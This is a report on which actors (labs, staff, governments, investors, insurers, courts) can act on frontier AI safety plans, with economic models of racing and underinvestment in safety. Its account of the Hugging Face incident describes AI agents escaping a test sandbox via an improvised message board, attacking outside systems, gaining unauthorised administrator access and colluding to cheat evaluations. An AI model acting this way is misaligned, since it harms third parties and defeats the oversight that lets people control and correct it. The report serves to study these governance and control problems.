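# Who must carry out AI safety plans, and how to get companies, governments and others to act on them

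## Who can act on frontier AI, and what each can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, carry out research tasks and work for long stretches without a person directing each step. A small number of companies, called frontier developers or labs, train these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Researchers inside and outside the labs worry that the models could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them, and have written a number of safety plans in response. A safety plan is any set of steps for keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe, whether it is meant for one company, one state or several states.

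Somebody has to carry out an AI safety plan, so this section covers who can act on frontier AI and what each of them can do.

Some safety measures can be carried out only by the company that develops the model. The essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* quotes Google's plan, which has two lines of defence: measures inside the model to keep it from pursuing the wrong goals, and measures around the model to limit the harm if it pursues them anyway. Only Google can apply these measures to Google's models. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is written for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose sole objective is to reduce the risk that AI systems or a group of people seize power. It discusses how such a company should divide its limited resources between goals as events unfold. It is presented as a rough playbook rather than a safety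 framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. Outsiders can at least argue that a company should keep to its published framework. Because nobody can hold a company to a playbook, and no real company has Magma's single aim, a plan like this assumes a lot about the people in charge.

### Building, checking and stopping

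In this report, a lever is any power that can change what a frontier developer does, such as a legislature's power to pass a law or an engineer's power to walk out. Stop authority is narrower. It includes the power to halt the training, release or use of a system, but not the power to warn or advise.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that different groups hold the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and that no structure connects them. They say that companies build and decide, independent evaluators can inspect and warn, investors can put a price on risk but more often reward speed, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

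A developer trains its own model, runs many of the tests on it, and can switch it off. According to UN India's *AI explained*, a United Nations panel made the point about testing with regard to safety assessments. A check or a stop that does not depend on the developer's consent has to come from someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which strengthens the outside check. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that they could find no lab that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

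They also count AI as under control only if someone identifiable can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it while that still changes the outcome, and must answer for failing to do so. A working off switch meets only the technical half of this standard. As a warning, they cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

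An incident in July 2026 shows how the three abilities can be separated within one company. OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in isolated virtual computers that should have cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned an internal software server into a message board, used the server to get online, and from 10 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could go on, as Axios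 reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July a security team responding to an outage closed some of the routes and rebuilt the server, after which the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents again, and staff began stopping the runs. The next day they connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and notified the company, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly disclosed its part. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could have halted the runs.

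OpenAI had the power to stop throughout, but it lacked a way to get information from the people who had noticed something to the people deciding whether to continue. Axios reports that the June responders traced the suspicious activity to the improvised message board, yet OpenAI writes that the leaders of the July response did not know the board existed. About two months passed between the first sign and an adequate understanding of it, even though OpenAI had full access to its own logs. An outside supervisor with the authority to order a stop would have faced the same delay unless somebody had brought it the right logs.

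After the incident, OpenAI asked METR, a research institute that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes the finished report as covering 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sightings in May and the week after 13 July, when the agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it. METR estimates that a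 full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The developer holds the evidence for such an inquiry, so for now it decides how much of that evidence anyone else sees.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three similar incidents, later four. In these, its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. A rival's announcement prompted Anthropic to search transcripts it already had, which is some evidence that the ability to check for problems does little until somebody has a reason to use it.

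### What each actor can do alone

Actors other than developers can also influence frontier AI. The table shows what each kind of actor can do on its own and the limits of its power.

| Actor | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and boards | Halt training, release or use of their own models; decide how much money, staff and compute (chips, data centres and electricity) go to safety | Slow a competitor |
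| Staff | Raise alarms, refuse work, resign, warn the public; in some posts, stop a test | Overrule management, or keep a project halted after they have left |
| Investors | Withhold money, vote their shares, press for new directors | Halt a run that the developer can fund from elsewhere |
| Chip makers and cloud providers | Refuse new sales; cut off rented computing where the contract allows it | Take back chips already sold; judge from a sale whether a model is safe |
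| US federal government | Bind every developer in the country by law, restrict chip exports, attach conditions to its own purchases, displace state laws (pre-emption) | Bind developers in China; act through an agency that has no power from Congress to do so |
| US states | Set duties for developers that do business there, and sue those that breach them | Guarantee that the duties survive a federal law that pre-empts them |
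| European Union | Set conditions for models on its market and fine companies that break them | Easily reach a model that a developer trains abroad and keeps for internal use |
| China | Order developers on its territory to stop; control what enters its market | Bind American developers, or convince Washington that it has stopped without letting anyone check |
| Courts | Award damages; order a party to stop, once somebody has brought a case | Open a case themselves |
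| Insurers | Refuse cover, raise its price, demand safeguards as a condition | Influence a developer that goes without cover, where no law or contract requires it |
| Auditors and outside evaluators | Test a developer's claims, warn, and publish what their terms of access allow | Enter without permission, or halt anything |
| Business customers | Refuse to buy, question suppliers before signing, overrule the AI in their own operations | Affect a model that is not for sale |
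| Voters | Replace legislators; in some US states, pass laws by ballot | Decide on any particular training run |

Different groups can act at different stages of a model's development and use. Investors and chip makers can act before a training run begins. Once it is under way, almost everyone who can interrupt it at short notice works for the developer or for a cloud provider, which would need a reason to look. Customers can act when they decide whether to buy, and courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so even a hospital or bank determined never to buy from a careless lab would have had no chance to refuse it.

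Laws can affect earlier stages of AI development than customers can, if they are written to do so. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, compares five developers. It lists California's SB 53 as a legal obligation for all five and the European Union's code of practice for four, one of which had accepted only the safety part. Governments can impose such duties on labs without giving any public official the power to halt a training run.

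A developer also permanently loses the authority to stop a model once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer can't shut them all down. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor. They still suggest a decision register and published timings for open models, but these would inform people about the next release without recalling the last one. For anyone relying on the developer's own power to stop a model, the decision to publish is therefore the one that matters.

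Military and intelligence uses have the thinnest public record and a high potential for irreversible harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues identify the budget as the way to influence them, since legislatures fund these programmes and can attach conditions to the money. This power is real but slow, and legislators have to know enough about a programme to ask for the right conditions.

A cloud provider might make outside supervision a condition of renting out its chips, and an insurer might make it a condition of cover. A developer can go elsewhere if one supplier imposes this condition, but much less easily if all of them do. Even then, Rosenbacke and colleagues think such private conditions would bind only developers willing to accept them, and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind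 of decision review it recommends. That interest is more relevant to their proposals, such as publicly naming an owner for each major decision, than to this point about contracts.

### Whom experts hold responsible

The table shows the powers each actor has, and there is also some survey evidence on who ought to use them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025 with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may revise their ratings in the next round. The experts rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each of 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to dangerous capabilities, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily").

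Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) also received 4 to 5 on most of them. Members of the public and others who are affected by AI but don't use it directly received 2 to 3, although the experts judged them among the most vulnerable. One participant wrote that governance actors bear even more responsibility than private companies because they are ultimately responsible for protecting the public.

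Saeri and colleagues defined an actor's responsibility for a risk as a mix of how far it should take the lead, how far it has the skills and resources to address the risk, and how far it contributes to the harm. Each rating combines all three in one number. A government might get a 5 because it ought to act, even if it has few people who understand the systems, and a developer might get a 5 because its models are the source of the harm. The ratings are therefore decent evidence of who experts think should be responsible, but weaker evidence of who is able to address the risks.

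The experts gave comparatively low responsibility to infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data. Yet some of the most ambitious safety plans depend on these companies, because so few firms design or make advanced AI chips. Both positions can be right if the experts were thinking mainly of who causes harm and the planners mainly of who could prevent it, but the study doesn't show whether they were.

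The same experts thought that action would make a limited difference. If companies and governments continued their existing practices, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, where catastrophic means, for instance, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If both made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the estimate fell to about 12%. The estimate for competition between developers or states fell from 16.6% to about 7%. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, so the drops of nine or ten points are not measured effects. They also left the phrase about pragmatic efforts vague on purpose, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

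### Plans sorted by political will

Anyone who writes a safety plan has to guess how much political will its addressees have, meaning how much those in charge of a company or a state will give up for the sake of safety. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, uses political will to sort plans into five kinds in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which deals with the danger that AI systems come to pursue goals their developers did not intend and take control from people. More political will means more lead time, the period in which people can work on safety before they must go ahead.

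- **Plan A** needs strong international cooperation. Governments buy about ten years, in which developers invest heavily in safety while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control.
- **Plan B** relies on the US government, which secures one to three years for concentrated safety work.
- **Plan C** relies on the leading AI company. It spends its own lead over its competitors, two to nine months, on the problem, and then hands over further work to AI systems quickly and perhaps rather roughly.
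- **Plan D** is for a company whose leadership gives hardly any backing. A small internal team with a limited share of the computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
- **Plan E** is the situation in which almost nobody is making a dedicated effort. The main job left is to create political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to test them against. The ranking of the plans is easier to defend than the percentages. Plan A provides a lead of ten years, compared with two to nine months in Plan C, and that much extra time for safety work would probably reduce the risk.

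Another reason to treat the 68-point gap with care is that it probably overstates how much the agreement alone would lower the risk. A world in which governments have agreed to a ten-year slowdown probably differs from ours in other ways. For example, it may have had clearer warnings or more competent institutions, and either would lower the risk by itself.

Greenblatt thinks most effort should go towards Plans C and D, which depend on the leaders and staff of AI companies, rather than Plan A, because he considers how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous it is. If no government will secure the decade of lead time in Plan A, people can still improve the situation by moving a company from almost no safety effort to a small safety team, or from a small team to a leadership that will use its lead for safety.

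Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a much longer scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Greenblatt. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation and says it is not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every respect) from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, shows how many parties would have to act. The two governments would direct the companies that design AI chips and the factories that make them, and each would admit the other's auditors to its data centres. Existing developers would keep training models, but in monitored facilities and under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise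 together.

The scenario reuses the letters of the 2025 scheme but changes what some of them stand for. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes the alternatives. Plan B is now a fight with China, in which the US tries to buy time by sabotaging rival projects. Plan C is still for the leader to use up its advantage. Plan D is now a race to superintelligence, roughly the course Mowshowitz thinks the world is mostly still on. The new Plan S would shut down development altogether. The scenario expresses some sympathy for Plan S but also doubt that such an agreement would be stable or win enough support.

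Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the new Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. He thinks incomplete versions would still do some good if they kept the core, which is verification (ways for each side to confirm that the other is keeping the deal) together with very strong transparency. This is compatible with his earlier advice to concentrate on companies, but it treats political will more as something people can raise and less as a condition they must plan around. Alexander expresses the hope through Milton Friedman's idea that real political change comes in a crisis, when those with a plausible plan ready have the advantage.

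## Why developers may spend too little on safety

A developer can halt its own models, but how readily it does so depends partly on what it stands to gain and lose. Economists have several explanations for why a profit-seeking company might take less care than would be good for others, and these explanations lead to different remedies.

Whether labs spend too little on safety depends on the standard used. One standard is what they would spend if they acted together to maximise their joint profits. A broader standard also counts the gains and losses of everyone else. The narrower standard is convenient because it doesn't require putting a price on lives. If labs fall short even by that standard, their own shareholders would be better off if every lab took more care.

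### One precaution, three labs

Suppose that three labs each have $300bn at stake, and that a catastrophe would ruin all three. One lab is considering a precaution that costs $5bn and cuts the chance of the catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The precaution is worth $3bn to that lab (1% of $300bn), which is less than it costs. It is also worth $3bn to each of the other two labs, which pay nothing. The total benefit is $9bn, so a single owner of all three labs would pay the $5bn.

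An externality is a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. If the lab skips the precaution, its rivals bear an expected loss of $6bn, and the public bears further losses. If the catastrophe also cost everyone else $10 trillion (an illustrative figure), the precaution would be worth another $100bn to them, but none of that would appear in the lab's accounts. Courts could make the lab bear some of the public's losses, but it cannot pay more than it owns.

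The precaution may also slow the lab down. Competition is partly a contest, in which one developer's gain from arriving first is another's loss. Suppose the lab expects to lose $5bn because customers go to its rivals instead. The rivals gain the same $5bn, so the lab bears a loss that the industry as a whole does not.

| $bn | The lab | All three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | −5 | −5 |
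| Lower risk of ruin | +3 | +9 |
| Falling behind | −5 | 0 |
| Total | −7 | +4 |

With these numbers, fixing only one problem would not make the precaution worthwhile for a lab. A lab that had to count the whole industry's risk would gain $9bn and lose $10bn. A lab that was protected from falling behind would still pay $5bn to gain $3bn. Now suppose a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, made all three labs take the precaution, and the three cuts in risk added up. Each lab would pay $5bn, gain $9bn and keep its place, so all three would have a reason to support the rule. Each would also have a reason to break it in secret, because it would save $5bn and gain another $5bn by getting ahead, while adding $3bn in risk to itself.

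The lab in this example fully understands the danger. One of the anonymous experts quoted by Saeri and colleagues expected market forces to push real companies, too, to release and promote models even when they knew internally that outsized harms were probable. But the result depends on the numbers in the example. A lab with more than $1 trillion at stake would take the precaution even if it expected to fall behind, unless the prize for arriving first had also grown.

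### Free research and untraceable harm

Some safety work produces knowledge that others can use. If one lab finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers and publishes it, rivals can use the method without paying for the research, so each lab has a reason to wait for another to do the work.

The loss from waiting depends on what the research is for. Suppose $5bn buys a method that all three labs can use at no further cost, and each lab that uses it lowers the shared risk by 1 point. The lab that pays gains $9bn, so it would rather pay than go without, and it wants its rivals to copy the method. But it would still prefer that someone else pay, because it would then get the $9bn for free. Research that mainly makes a product more reliable is harder to justify, because rivals who copy it remove the sales advantage that would have repaid the cost. A joint fund would help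 in both cases. One participant in the study by Saeri and colleagues suggested that developers form a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) through which they could also collaborate on safety research.

Developers also have less incentive to spend on safety when harms are hard to trace, because courts, customers and the press can penalise a developer only for damage that somebody connects with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message may never learn which model wrote it. If victims could trace only one such harm in four, a developer that paid for every traced harm would bear only a quarter of the damage.

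Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies handle the same model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that a company supplying a model faces neither liability nor direct damage to its reputation when a customer's product misbehaves, because the supplier doesn't fully control how the customer further trains and deploys the model. Even a direct attack can be hard to attribute. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI's staff took four days to connect it with their own agents.

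Tracing a harm to the model that caused it matters most when the developer stays in business afterward, because a developer destroyed by a catastrophe loses everything whether or not anyone can prove whose model caused it.

### Models of the race

Formal work on AI races goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The paper models developers that each make a single, final decision, and shows how wanting to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed the same rivalry without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

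Later papers examine the effects of policy and industry structure. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager study compute prices and safety subsidies. In the three-lab example, a subsidy would have to exceed $7bn to change the lab's decision. That is more than the precaution costs, because the lab also needs compensation for falling behind. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that an industry with a fixed pool of resources shifts resources towards speed when it splits into more firms.

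Real labs can watch one another and change course, but a model with one final decision leaves this out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

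Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of risk that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the actual, changing risk does. When firms respond only to their current positions, the equilibria (patterns of behaviour from which neither firm gains by departing alone) fall into three ranges:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), all-out racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a joint pace along the threshold.
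- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The lower limit exists because a firm that races from a tie at the threshold can guarantee itself at least what it would earn if both raced, whatever its rival does. If that is more than it would earn by pacing, no promise from the rival will stop it from racing.

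When the effective hazard is between the two limits, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one worked case, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the rival always races, a leader that keeps to the threshold until the rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. Slowing down would reduce the leader's profit by only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm still won't do it. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader earns more by slowing down.

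This is more hopeful than the three-lab example, because two selfish firms can restrain each other without any government if the danger is great enough and each expects the other to respond. Faster safety progress, greater risk and more patience all favour pacing, but secrecy works against it. At intermediate risk, a long delay between building a model and deploying it lets a firm gain a large lead before its rival notices, and once the delay passes a certain length, the firms no longer restrain each other.

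Even a leader following the pacing strategy keeps racing if capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime. In the model, both firms also know the risk. Real executives disagree about it, and by this logic one who thinks it is low would race.

### How much of the race the contest explains

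Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size of the externality and the contest. He models competing labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed, it puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and better models help with research, so progress accelerates. The lab takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months to get through the second.

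The **hazard** is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Gan has in mind catastrophes in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and escape human control. Part of the hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and this risk accumulates for as long as the lab stays at that level. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows, and this risk accumulates with each gain in capability.

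**Safety knowledge.** Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies both parts of the hazard by e^(−S). A year of research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that slows down therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month", which is 8.3% at full speed.

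If no catastrophe happens, every lab keeps a basic value and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are tied.

The next step is to ask when a lab would accept another month of delay. Under a common rule that maximises the three labs' joint payoff, the only cost of delay is that they receive their money later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The prize drops out, since one of the labs will win it at any pace. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so a month must save three times as much hazard, 0.75%, before the lab will wait. The contest raises this hurdle much further:

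Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The racing lab's hurdle is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 6%. Gan removes one cause at a time to find out how much of this 69-point gap in risk is due to the contest. If he removes the contest first, by awarding the prize by lottery, the labs take 55 months and the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he instead starts with the externality, by making each lab count all the hazard its own research adds while it still competes for the prize, the risk falls to 33%. Removing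 the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. Gan repeats the exercise for a world where racing at full speed carries a 25% risk.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
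|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower figure of 25%, the externality explains more than half of the gap on average. Someone who accepts that figure should therefore focus more on making labs bear the risk they impose on one another, and less on the prize for arriving first.

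#### What Gan assumes

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also took from it the number of companies and an estimate that a government cap on risk, checked by outside assessors, would cut the 75% to about 40%. The 25% comes from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan assumed values for the growth of compute, the size of the prize, the loss from waiting, and how much of the hazard comes from using models rather than training new ones.

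Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the assumed speed impatience and the externality don't explain. Gan acknowledges that this choice largely determines the contest's part in the hurdle. If labs move fast for another reason, such as their leaders thinking the danger is far below 75%, this method would attribute that effect to the contest too.

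Removing the contest first still closes 69% to 96% of the gap when Gan varies the other inputs one at a time. But no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. In the low-risk case, impatience and the externality alone would make labs go faster than the assumed speed.

The 69-month figure also has caveats. Under the common rule, labs put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research, nearly halting it, and the calculation ignores what the public would lose by waiting years longer for better models. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the risk would still be 47%.

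In this model, if every lab raised the safety share of its budget from 5% to 25%, the risk under racing would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs would respond by racing faster. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from one lab's restraint or from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

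The number of labs also affects the risk. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on how many labs there are, the risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. If each additional lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

#### Publishing every finding

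Gan's most surprising result is that open source would slow labs to the pace of the common rule, even if they still decided separately. By open source, he means that every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. The externality disappears too, because each lab's research moves everyone's frontier, and its influence on the shared hazard is proportional to its influence on everyone's arrival date.

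In practice, developers release their work after a delay, which restores part of the contest. Labs also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish. Gan's hazard is losing control of AI during development. It doesn't include the misuse of published models by criminals or hostile states, so the result is not a general argument for releasing model weights. But it does show that racing is worthwhile partly because developers keep their capability research secret.

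Gan's model leaves out free-riding on safety research, since each lab builds up its own knowledge and safety effort is fixed. It also gives customers almost no role. The labs that devote 25% of their compute to safety use the other 75% for capability research, leaving none to serve customers.

### A race between paid volunteers

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. The main statistical analyses cover 338 participants.

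In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

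Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to play Safe more often than people facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so a very low risk did seem to make some difference.

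The findings that give the paper its title came from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after seeing these results. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe. This pattern was statistically significant in all four main regressions that tested it, but it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in the regression the researchers had registered in advance (p = 0.057).

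The evidence on falling behind is weaker and doesn't fully support the paper's title. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the main measure of race position was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of the same four regressions, and its effect depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Reckless players endangered only their own winnings, so there was competition but no externality. Even so, more than half of the choices were Unsafe when always choosing Unsafe carried a 90% chance of losing everything after a win. If a study designed to test it confirms that players tend to copy their opponent, that would fit the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm's restraint depends on what it expects from the other. Companies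 with boards, lawyers and billions at stake may well behave differently from volunteers playing for £2.

### When customers pay for safety

The argument against this is that buyers dislike unsafe products. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its clients. In the three-lab example, the lab would take the precaution if customers paid it more than $7bn extra for the safer product.

Tsoy works out this argument for a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build it into their products. His example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money through damaged reputations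 or fines.

Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Competition for customers also makes labs race in Gan's model, but here safety helps an agency win them. Spending can even exceed the level that is best for firms and consumers together, although this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Under Tsoy's formula, such excess spending can't happen with two firms, and with three it can happen only if their products are close substitutes.

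However, more intense competition can also lower total safety spending, because it reduces the agencies' profits and so leaves each of them with less to gain from investing.

The provider is in a worse position because its safety training benefits every agency at once, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with each one. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more training, but they can't do so because each negotiates separately. This resembles the problem of safety research that rivals can use for free, except that here the free users are customers. But the provider earns more from each improvement as it serves more agencies, and with enough of them it may do all the safety training itself.

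Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position, so the encouraging half of Tsoy's result applies mainly to their customers. His main model has only one provider, so it can't show how competition between frontier labs would affect safety spending. It also deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and covers errors that companies can reduce with more training data, such as toxic language and unqualified advice. Customers notice these errors and can switch providers. They have much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would harm them just as much if they bought from someone else.

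Fear of a backlash might give developers some of the incentive to invest in safety that customers don't. One expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues thought developers would want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of how the public and regulators would react. This gives every lab a reason to be careful. But a backlash would also hurt labs that had nothing to do with the accident, so part of the harm is another externality.

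## The view that developers should take the lead

Competition may reward haste, but people at each lab still decide when to train a model, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. One view is that these people should go first instead of waiting for a law or a treaty. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He thinks a careful developer can do a good deal right away, and that governments should then make the others match it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large tech companies "as a complete solution".

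### Why start with the developers

Developers know their own systems best because they hold the training records, test results and logs. They can't publish all of these without helping criminals or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators to understand a frontier company's systems as well as the company does. Until evaluators do, insiders are in the best position to make good safety decisions, provided they want to.

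Developers can also act fast. Amodei promised in mid-September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the first team had started by 15 October. But the Hugging Face incident showed that this speed helps only once a company understands that something is wrong.

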